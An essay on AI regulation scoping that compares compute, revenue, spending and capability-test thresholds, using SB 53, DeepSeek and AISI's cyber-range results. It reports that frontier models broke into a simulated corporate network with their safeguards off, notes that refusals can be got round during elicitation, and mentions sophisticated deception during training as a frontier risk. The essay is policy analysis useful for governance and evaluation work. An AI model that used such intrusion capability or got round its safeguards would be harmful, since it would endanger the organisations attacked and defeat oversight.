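Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before they answer. This takes more inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it, and often produces better answers. A training compute threshold doesn't count inference, and legislators would struggle to write a threshold that did, because the amount of inference can change from one request to the next.

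Models are taught to reason during post-training, the stage after the main training run, and these methods have already disrupted the link between training compute and quality. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Every earlier GPT model had taken more training compute than the one before.

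Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found that tripling post-training could help at least as much as tripling pre-training, while adding far less compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million.

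OpenAI could have used these post-training methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch's researchers think it chose not to because experiments on large models take more time and computing, good post-training data was scarce, and it faced pressure from competitors. If so, GPT-5 was smaller because OpenAI was in a hurry, and compute may become a better guide again once developers learn to apply post-training at full scale. The researchers therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the highest of any model. That score isn't enough to tell whether the compute forecast was right, since GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 despite being smaller.

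GPT-4.5 also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell who has crossed a threshold. Epoch AI's list puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below 10^26. But the illustration above assumes $200 million of pre-training, which would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million per 10^26. The smaller figure comes from test scores, a method that underestimates the compute of models that perform badly for their size, and GPT-4.5 may have been one of them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

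The same Epoch AI article on GPT-5, published on September 26, 2025, reports that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had taken less than three times more compute than GPT-4, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so most of the best models were well below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, which Newsom signed three days after the article appeared.

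A few months before GPT-5, Arnold and Bernardo defended the use of training compute despite the rise of inference. They granted that more inference gives better results, but argued that for any fixed amount of inference, the model with more training compute tends to do better. This is probably still true among models of the same generation that share the same methods. GPT-5 is a reason for caution about comparing models across generations, which a law with a fixed compute threshold requires every year.

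The shift also undermines Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training, which relied partly on the rest being about 1 percent as large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if pre-training compute stayed constant, post-training would go from 1 percent of pre-training to 100 percent in eight months, and a count of pre-training alone would miss half of the operations. This growth can't last long, because post-training would soon use up the whole budget.

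A threshold on the final training run also covers a shrinking share of developers' computing. Epoch AI's analysis of media reports indicates that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving customers. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2026, capacity for running AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

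### Counting a teacher's work

The working group's remaining worry is how to count training compute when a new model learns from an older one. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Developers also train models on synthetic data from larger ones. In either case, some of the new model's abilities come from the computing used to train the older one.

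Suppose a teacher model with 10^12 parameters took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and then writes 10^12 tokens of text, from which a student model learns in a run of 10^25 operations. The student's total is 10^25 if only its own run counts. Writing the text took the teacher about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 in all, which raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25. A recital to the EU's AI Act supports including the compute used to write such text. Adding the teacher's own training raises the total to 2.1 × 10^26. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the larger model that wrote its data, but leaves the question open.

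Counting only the compute used to train a distilled model would let a developer acquire much of a frontier model's ability while staying far below the threshold. But if the original model's training compute counts as well, a graduate student who trains a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a commercial chatbot has crossed 10^26 operations. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that whether to count the original model's compute should depend on the legal duty in question. The state can regulate one model in a family of similar ones where covering them all would only repeat paperwork, but a rule meant to prevent a particular harm may have to cover the distilled versions too.

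### How many models cross the line

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's AI computing would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They calculated that rate by giving one analyst's estimate of 3.4 three times the weight of the historical rate of 6.3. They assumed that 40 percent of this computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models covered by the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

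| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In April 2025, estimates put about 30 public models above 10^25 training operations and two above 10^26. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is consistent with those estimates. It includes 33 models and names 22 more that Epoch's researchers thought were probably below 10^25 but couldn't rule out, so the true number could have been anywhere from 33 to 55. The list gives figures above 10^26 for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. It gives no figure for eight of the 33.

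The forecast deserves wide margins of error. Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023 and call this considerable evidence for the forecast. But they fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so those years were not an independent test. They also note that public estimates of the share of computing used for training vary widely. One model they cite puts it at 90 percent in 2024, while they start from 40 percent. Their database lowers the counts by including only notable models, but raises them by including models that a given law would not cover because their developers offer them only in other countries.

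They also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The number of new models it covers stays almost level, at a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, which would be convenient for a small regulator. If the threshold had been based on Grok-3 in 2025, it would have been 4.6 × 10^25 operations. By Epoch's estimates, that would have covered Claude Sonnet 4, at 5.0 × 10^25, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.4 × 10^25.

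Under a moving threshold, a developer planning a run would have to know how large its competitors' runs were, and they might not say. A more basic problem, as Kumar and Manning acknowledge, is that a moving threshold makes sense only if the danger depends on how close a model is to the frontier. A level of ability that is enough to help someone make a weapon will still be enough after the frontier advances.

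### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against these thresholds in her 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questioning whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warning that compute thresholds could soon be obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote her observation that many large improvements in performance are "completely ignored by compute thresholds", because they add nothing to the count of training compute. They also cite legal scholar Sandra Wachter's complaint that a threshold rewards developers for getting under it without making their models any safer.

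Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised relevant challenges but lacked nuance about what compute measures and what the thresholds are for, and that she inaccurately described the regulations that already used them. They agree with her more than this suggests, and cite her paper when they call compute a very crude proxy. The disagreement is partly about what thresholds should determine. If crossing one determined which safeguards a company had to adopt, Hooker's objections would be almost decisive. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, it determines only which companies must notify the government and test their models, and a crude measure may be good enough for that.

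Hooker also disagrees with Heim and Koessler about how quickly the relationship between compute and risk will change. Heim and Koessler expected it to change gradually, while Hooker expected faster change. So far the evidence favors Hooker. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the post-training methods of late 2024 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance about tenfold, and within a year a leading developer had built its flagship model around them. Even so, Epoch still calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities because it is linked to benchmark performance.

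Later defenders of compute thresholds have tended to propose fixes. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that distillation and greater use of compute for inference weaken training compute as a proxy for risk, and they would adjust the counting rules to account for this. But each adjustment makes compute harder to count and the result easier to dispute, and compute was chosen largely because it was easy to count. Arnold and Bernardo would leave the counting rules unchanged and recommended that the working group pair compute with capability tests, which are more closely related to risk and adapt better as the technology changes.

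### An initial filter, if anything

Heim and Koessler call this limited use of training compute an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold notifies the regulator, tests the model and assesses its risks. The safeguards it needs depend on how the results compare with set levels of dangerous ability. The state can require a few precautions in the meantime and drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EPA takes a similar approach to assessing pollution damage to wildlife and plants. It first checks whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and carries out a full assessment only if they do.

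When a compute threshold serves only as a first filter, including a harmless model does little damage, because its developer has to run some tests but then avoids the heavier duties. The filter can still miss dangerous models, since nobody examines a model below the threshold. Better algorithms, heavier inference and distillation make such misses more likely because they produce capable models with little training compute. The case for using compute as a filter therefore favors a low threshold with light duties. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026, a threshold of 10^25 operations would mean screening about 77 models, instead of 24 at 10^26.

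The working group supports compute thresholds less strongly than Heim and Koessler, who call training compute currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues state that thresholds based on costs such as training compute "should not be used alone". They add that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as a cheap initial filter.

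The working group says compute may still be the most attractive option, but only "within the family of cost-level metrics". Other metrics in that family, such as the size of the data set or the money spent on training, are difficult to calibrate from one developer to another. The working group does not rank compute above test results or numbers of users. It calls thresholds based on risk tests and on observed impact promising for safety policy, with practical problems still to solve.

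The group's final report also left open which metrics to combine with compute, although Arnold and Bernardo had asked the group to spell out the case for capability tests. The legislature later chose revenue, which measures the company and gives little information about what its models can do.

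## Developer size and revenue

Revenue is only one measure of a company's size, and other measures can rank the same companies differently. Recent proposals for AI laws have drawn on five measures. Headcount is the number of employees. Total revenue is a company's annual sales before costs, and AI revenue is the part that comes from AI products. Research spending includes researchers' salaries, rented computing and failed experiments. Capital spending covers long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips.

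Two hypothetical companies show how much the choice matters. One is a retailer with a small team trying out AI in its shops. The other is a young laboratory that trains large models on rented chips, with rich investors and few customers.

| Measure | Retailer | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 200,000 | 150 |
| Total revenue | $80 billion | $20 million |
| AI revenue | None | $20 million |
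| AI research spending | $30 million | $1.5 billion |
| Capital spending | $3 billion, nearly all on shops and warehouses | $50 million |

The retailer is far bigger than the laboratory by headcount, total revenue and capital spending, although only the laboratory is anywhere near building a frontier model. The laboratory ranks higher by AI revenue, but its $20 million is far below the $500 million threshold in SB 53. Only AI research spending clearly distinguishes the laboratory, and even that depends on whether it rents or buys its chips. If it bought them instead of renting them, much of the $1.5 billion would become capital spending, and its research budget would look modest.

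### The working group's objections to company size

Bommasani and colleagues call generic thresholds on company size "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". They argue that such thresholds may miss small organisations that build influential and possibly dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. The thresholds may also cover huge companies in other industries that are only exploring AI, because total staff or revenue doesn't separate a company's AI work from its other work. They add that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by some conventional measures, such as headcount.

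A law that applied to every company with more than $500 million in revenue would cover airlines and supermarket chains. Requiring the company to have also trained a very large model would exclude nearly all of them. But this extra condition can't bring in small, influential developers, because it only narrows the set of companies covered. To include them, the legislature would have to join the two conditions with "or", and the law would then cover airlines and supermarket chains again.

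The remark about Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI holds for headcount but not for money. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised more than $100 billion. Bommasani and colleagues also limit their warning to "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. AI revenue and AI research spending are specific to the industry, so the warning doesn't rule out using either.

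### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of a hedge fund called High-Flyer (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, a newsletter article, recounts that a supercomputer with more than a thousand high-end chips went online in March 2020 and cost over 100 million yuan (about $14 million). High-Flyer announced DeepSeek three years later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, ruled out fundraising, a stock market listing and commercialisation. DeepSeek was therefore an unusual small company, with little reason to earn revenue and a parent willing to pay for its research.

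A headcount or revenue threshold could well have missed DeepSeek in January 2025, when its reasoning model R1 made it famous. But a compute threshold might have missed it too, since DeepSeek-v2, from 2024, had used about a hundredth of the operations in SB 53's threshold. Spending thresholds face the same difficulty. The Straits Times attributed a $1 trillion fall in global markets to DeepSeek's ability to compete with Silicon Valley's leaders at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek was a hard case for any rule that measures what goes into a model, but Bommasani and colleagues cite it only against measures of the company.

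The market's reaction is also better evidence of influence than of danger. Investors took notice, but a legislator can't tell from their reaction whether R1 could help someone make a pathogen, and the working group's passage on company size cites no test result on that point.

By late 2026 DeepSeek no longer looked small. It took its first outside money in June, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang. A second round raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that Liang told investors in September that revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

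DeepSeek also plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's top AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funking*. If each chip ran at 35 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the centre would perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Even at a quarter of that speed, it would need less than three months.

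Most size thresholds would therefore cover DeepSeek now or soon, about twenty months after it released R1. DeepSeek let anyone download that model, so a duty that takes effect in late 2026 can affect the company's next models but not the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Three weeks after the working group's final report, the Carnegie Endowment published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In it, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law's coverage should be based on whether a company is a large AI developer, and should depend less on the properties of its models. They thank Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, for comments.

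Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that compute will get harder to count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a law would have to specify whether the repeated part counts twice. If models go on learning after release, the law would need a rule for when training ends. If a covered model discovers a better design and its developer uses it to train a much smaller successor, someone would have to decide whether the successor is covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think each question has many possible answers and expect states to choose different ones, so one state's law could cover a model that a nearly identical law in another state leaves out.

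They also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together. For example, a developer might keep dangerous biological data out of its most capable model but have a weaker model with that data.

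Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug companies with banks. A manufacturer usually can't make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so American law mostly regulates drugs one product at a time. A bank's safe product can suddenly become risky if the bank's own processes fail, so the law mostly regulates the bank. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because the developer has to keep watching for new attacks for as long as people use it.

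Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a law that required a report for each new model would have to specify which adjustments count. A company-based law could instead require regular reports on any major new abilities the developer has found in its systems, however it divides those systems into models.

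Most of this supports imposing duties that cover a developer's whole operation. It is much less useful for deciding which developers to cover. A legislature could select them by training compute and still require them to guard against insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say that a law covering every company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations could be a sensible intermediate step, though they prefer a trigger based on the company alone.

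Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work on advanced models trained on extensive and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of broad abilities at or above the level of typical human thinking. They offer the wording as an illustration and say legislators could change the figure or count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten companies are building frontier systems in the United States.

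This trigger answers the working group's objection about other industries, since the retailer's $30 million is far below $1 billion. The words "plans to spend" also help, because they cover a newly funded laboratory before its first big training run. But outsiders can't easily check a company's internal spending plans, and a company near the threshold could argue at length about the purpose of its research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's best answer is that few companies will be near the threshold.

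They also expect a company threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because frontier companies and their spending change more slowly than the models. That is plausible for the largest American developers but less true of challengers. DeepSeek, for example, went from a rule against fundraising in 2023 to raising more than $22 billion in 2026.

One objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that a developer could split its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. They reply that American courts can already look past a company's separate legal identity to its owners, and that labour and banking law have tests for treating related companies as one. They add that so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Both replies are stronger for an American company than for one whose parent and records are in China.

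Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that rules for the biggest developers will miss much of the risk if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They concede that such rules might then not be enough, but maintain that society would still need them because the most advanced models may bring dangers that no earlier model had, such as sophisticated deception during training. For everything behind the frontier, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They mention limits on who may use or possess powerful models, which they fear would threaten personal liberty, and they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

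Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he worried that small, specialised models could also be dangerous. A $1 billion spending threshold would do even less to address those models than SB 1047's $100 million threshold for the cost of a single training run.

### Anthropic's two figures

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on July 7, 2025, the same day as Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, recommends disclosure duties for only the largest developers. It would identify frontier models by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Its example thresholds for company size, which Anthropic had discussed internally, were annual revenue "on the order of $100 million" or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. Anthropic invited start-ups to comment on the figures and wanted lawmakers to review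 them periodically.

The revenue threshold covers developers that already sell a lot, and the spending threshold covers those that have money but few customers, such as the hypothetical laboratory. Because either research or capital spending counts, it makes little difference whether a developer rents or buys its chips. The wording leaves open whether crossing one threshold would be enough or whether lawmakers should choose between them.

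Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid burdening start-ups and small developers whose models carry little risk to national security or of catastrophic harm. Paperwork is probably harder for a small company to handle, but Anthropic offers no evidence that small companies' models are low-risk, a question on which Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek. In a later statement on complying with SB 53, Anthropic again wanted rules only for "established" frontier developers, which would presumably leave out a company in DeepSeek's position in early 2025.

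Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It described the safety framework it wanted the law to require as similar to the policy it already had, so it would have to do little extra to comply. But a company trying to use regulation against smaller rivals would have asked for lower thresholds, or none.

Anthropic had changed its proposal by June 2026. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The revenue threshold is five times the 2025 example, now counts only AI revenue, and would rise with inflation. The framework now makes explicit that either revenue or spending is enough, so it could cover a laboratory that has no sales but spends enough on research. It no longer counts capital spending, which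 may make a developer that buys its chips look smaller. Anthropic also suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do, because the computing needed to train a dangerous one may fall.

### What revenue does well

Revenue does well on timing, one of the working group's three practical tests, because a company already knows last year's figure when it plans a training run. It is also simple to state because accountants, investors and tax authorities already use it.

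AI revenue is harder to define than total revenue. Suppose a software company adds a chatbot to its office programs and raises the monthly price from $20 to $25. It could report AI revenue of $5 per customer, $25, or something in between. Using total revenue avoids this problem, and counting the rest of the business does little harm if the law also has a compute threshold.

Companies are unlikely to shrink to stay below a revenue threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that complying takes ten specialists at $300,000 each, or $3 million a year. A developer that turned away $30 million in sales to stay under $500 million would probably lose far more than it saved. It could instead delay some invoices from December to January. It could also sell through a sister company, which is why SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates.

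Lawmakers treat revenue as a measure of ability to pay because the same $3 million compliance cost is 0.6 percent of $500 million in revenue but 15 percent of the laboratory's $20 million. Yet the laboratory also spends $1.5 billion a year on research, and $3 million is 0.2 percent of that, so its revenue suggests far less ability to pay than its research budget does.

### Where revenue misleads

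Revenue most clearly fails as a measure of a developer's ability to pay when its money comes from investors. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, in June 2026. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, that would pay for about 105 training runs at SB 53's threshold. Such a developer may also be in no hurry to sell anything. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that his main goal was to advance the technology rather than make money from it.

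A government that wants a strong domestic laboratory for strategic reasons may also support it for years even if it earns little revenue. China's national AI fund took part in DeepSeek's June round, and Sacra reports that the fund was exempt from a five-year lock-up on investors' money.

Private companies' figures are also hard to check. The $1 billion figure for DeepSeek comes from unnamed people describing what Liang told investors. In July 2026, the Chinese trade outlet TMTPost reported in *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* that the company was still in talks with accounting firms and planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December. Until a company publishes audited accounts, California officials may have to rely mostly on news reports. The state can demand financial records from a company based in California, but would have much more trouble getting them from one in Hangzhou.

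The $1 billion is also a run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year and can be much higher than what a growing company has earned. A developer might earn $10 million a month from January to June, $30 million in July, $60 million in August and $83 million in each of the last four months. By September its run rate is about $1 billion, but its revenue for the calendar year is $482 million. If a law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, as SB 53 does, and sets the threshold at $500 million, this developer stays below it throughout the following year. It could train and release several models in that time.

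Revenue is likely to understate reach more for a developer like DeepSeek, which lets people download its models, than for one that charges for every request. The Straits Times notes that Chinese companies typically let customers download and modify their low-cost models. Each person who runs a copy on their own computer adds to the model's influence but may add nothing to its developer's revenue.

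A company's revenue doesn't measure what its models can do, even if the figure is exact and audited. If two developers trained identical models, and one sold access while the other released its weights for free, a revenue threshold could cover only the first. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would rather have Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks, and to update the definition as the technology advances.

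Legislators working on SB 53 knew that developers with fewer resources might also be dangerous. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the early July 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers counted as large. If the Attorney General concluded that developers with fewer resources might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to promptly report this to the Legislature and propose a way to manage the risk. The Attorney General could not have added those developers to the definition until the Legislature passed another law.

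## Thresholds based on evaluated risk

Testing a model gives a regulator much better evidence of whether it could help someone break into a power company, which can't be determined from the developer's revenue or the number of operations used in training. A law could cover any developer whose model passes a certain test of hacking skill, regardless of training cost or revenue. It would then cover developers of the small, specialised models that worried Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047.

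Bommasani and colleagues find thresholds based on evaluated risk promising because they fit the usual purpose of safety laws. These laws try to change how developers behave, either to prevent malicious misuse of models or to limit the harm from wide use. Test results are directly relevant to misuse, since evaluators can measure how well a model carries out cyberattacks or produces sexual images of children. The working group worries that nobody has settled which of these tests legislators can trust.

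### Risk, capability and compute

Tests measure what a model can do, which only partly determines the risk it poses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold that people often confuse. A compute threshold is a number of training operations, a capability threshold is something the model can do, and a risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a risk threshold might bar a model from raising the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

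An example with invented figures shows how a risk threshold can produce a capability threshold. Suppose 20 groups a year try to shut down a power company, each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and a success costs $500 million. The expected damage is 20 × 0.01 × $500 million, or $100 million a year. If the public will tolerate another $50 million a year, a model may raise each group's chance to 1.5 percent at most. Evaluators then estimate how skilled at hacking a model would have to be to raise it that far, and that level of skill becomes the capability threshold.

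The tolerable increase depends on how many groups are trying, which nobody knows. If there are 200 instead of 20, it shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to trigger further safety measures, up to and including a pause. Compute would serve only to pick out models for a closer look. Risk thresholds would be the ideal trigger if estimates of risk ever became reliable.

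Risk thresholds can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for every danger, so a company can set them equally strictly for hacking and for biological weapons. Capability thresholds lack a common unit, so a company that relies on them may tolerate far more risk from one danger than from the other without noticing.

When Koessler and her co-authors wrote their paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but no regulator used them. The companies' thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed. A scoping law would use the same kind of test score to determine whether the developer had any duties, so a wrong score would have much more serious consequences.

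### From a harm to a legal test

Legislators who base a threshold on evaluated risk must first choose which harm to test for, because a model can be very good at hacking and poor at chemistry. A law covering both cyberattacks and chemical weapons needs at least two tests, and legislators must decide whether crossing one threshold is enough for the law to apply.

Some harms are much easier to test for than others. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Someone making a weapon would still have to get the materials and do the work by hand, so it's hard to say which test score should concern legislators. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so evaluators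 can simulate nearly all of it.

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the hardest one, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI planted no route to the goal. The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and has to recover a scrambled password that gives control of the company's research systems. AISI published results for three OpenAI models on December 1, 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

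Evaluators also have to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. A model that refuses to attack anything will fail a hacking test, but someone may find a way round the refusal. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A legal test would have to specify whether safeguards are on or off. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos 5.2 is for approved organisations. If evaluators tested them as sold, the two could fall on opposite sides of a threshold, although anyone who stole the weights would have the same model either way.

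The time allowed matters as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half its runs, but GPT-6 Astra would have run out of time in at least half of the runs it completed. A law that applied to models with a success rate above 50 percent would then have covered GPT-6.2 Astra and left out GPT-6 Astra because of the time limit.

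A small number of test attempts leaves a model's true success rate uncertain, which makes a cut-off harder to set. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is at least 78 percent. By the same arithmetic, a model that fails all twelve could still have a success rate of up to 22 percent. Even a 10 percent rate could be dangerous, because ten independent attempts, costing $1,680 at $168 each, would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers may not get ten tries, since a failed one can alert the defenders, but a 50 percent cut-off would be lenient if they do.

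Finally, the law has to say who runs the test and when. The developer has the earliest access and the most to gain from a low score. A government laboratory is more independent but can be late. AISI published its Zero Energy result for GPT-6 Astra about three months after OpenAI began releasing the model. Careful testers also make mistakes. Help Net Security reports that a badly configured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the computers meant to block them. AISI disclosed the error, and the result is still impressive, but a developer that faced millions of dollars in compliance costs because of it would have a good case for a retest.

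### What OpenAI and Anthropic declared in 2026

Developers already grade their models on scales they designed themselves. OpenAI's scale, the Preparedness Framework, uses the levels High and Critical in each of three categories. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, so the same level covers systems sixteen months apart.

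Anthropic's weapons thresholds describe how a model could help its user. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 means that it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026). The table compares Opus 5.5, a September model, with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

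| Area | OpenAI on GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical | No level; test results and safeguards instead |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | High | Far from replacing its researchers; no sustained doubling of the pace of development |
| Harm from a misaligned model | Not among the three categories | Risk of catastrophe low |

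A legislator couldn't write a common scoping rule from these columns. A law that covered every developer with a model rated Critical for cyberattacks would cover OpenAI but not Anthropic, because Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 gives no such rating. Anthropic's last row is also a different kind of measure, because "low" describes a risk rather than an ability. Anthropic had raised that estimate from "very low" in August, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

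The companies can also change their scales. In August 2026 Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). A company may have good reasons to do this as its understanding improves, but if a statute had used those thresholds to decide whom it covered, Anthropic would have changed the scope of a law that applied to it.

Independent testing can make a declared risk level more credible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra is rated Critical because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The model succeeded at a very similar task on Zero Energy, a cyber range built by AISI. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's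 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The test doesn't fully support the claim. Nobody was watching the simulated network or responding to the intrusion, AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and the company was small, with no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model could all have improved the results.

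### Open-weight models a few months behind

Common tests are most useful for comparing developers that publish little about themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with that of earlier models from American companies. It estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

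The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from a cyber range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the short tasks. On the range, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking at the time. The 4-to-7-month estimate is therefore fair for GLM-5.2 but too short for DeepSeek on long attacks.

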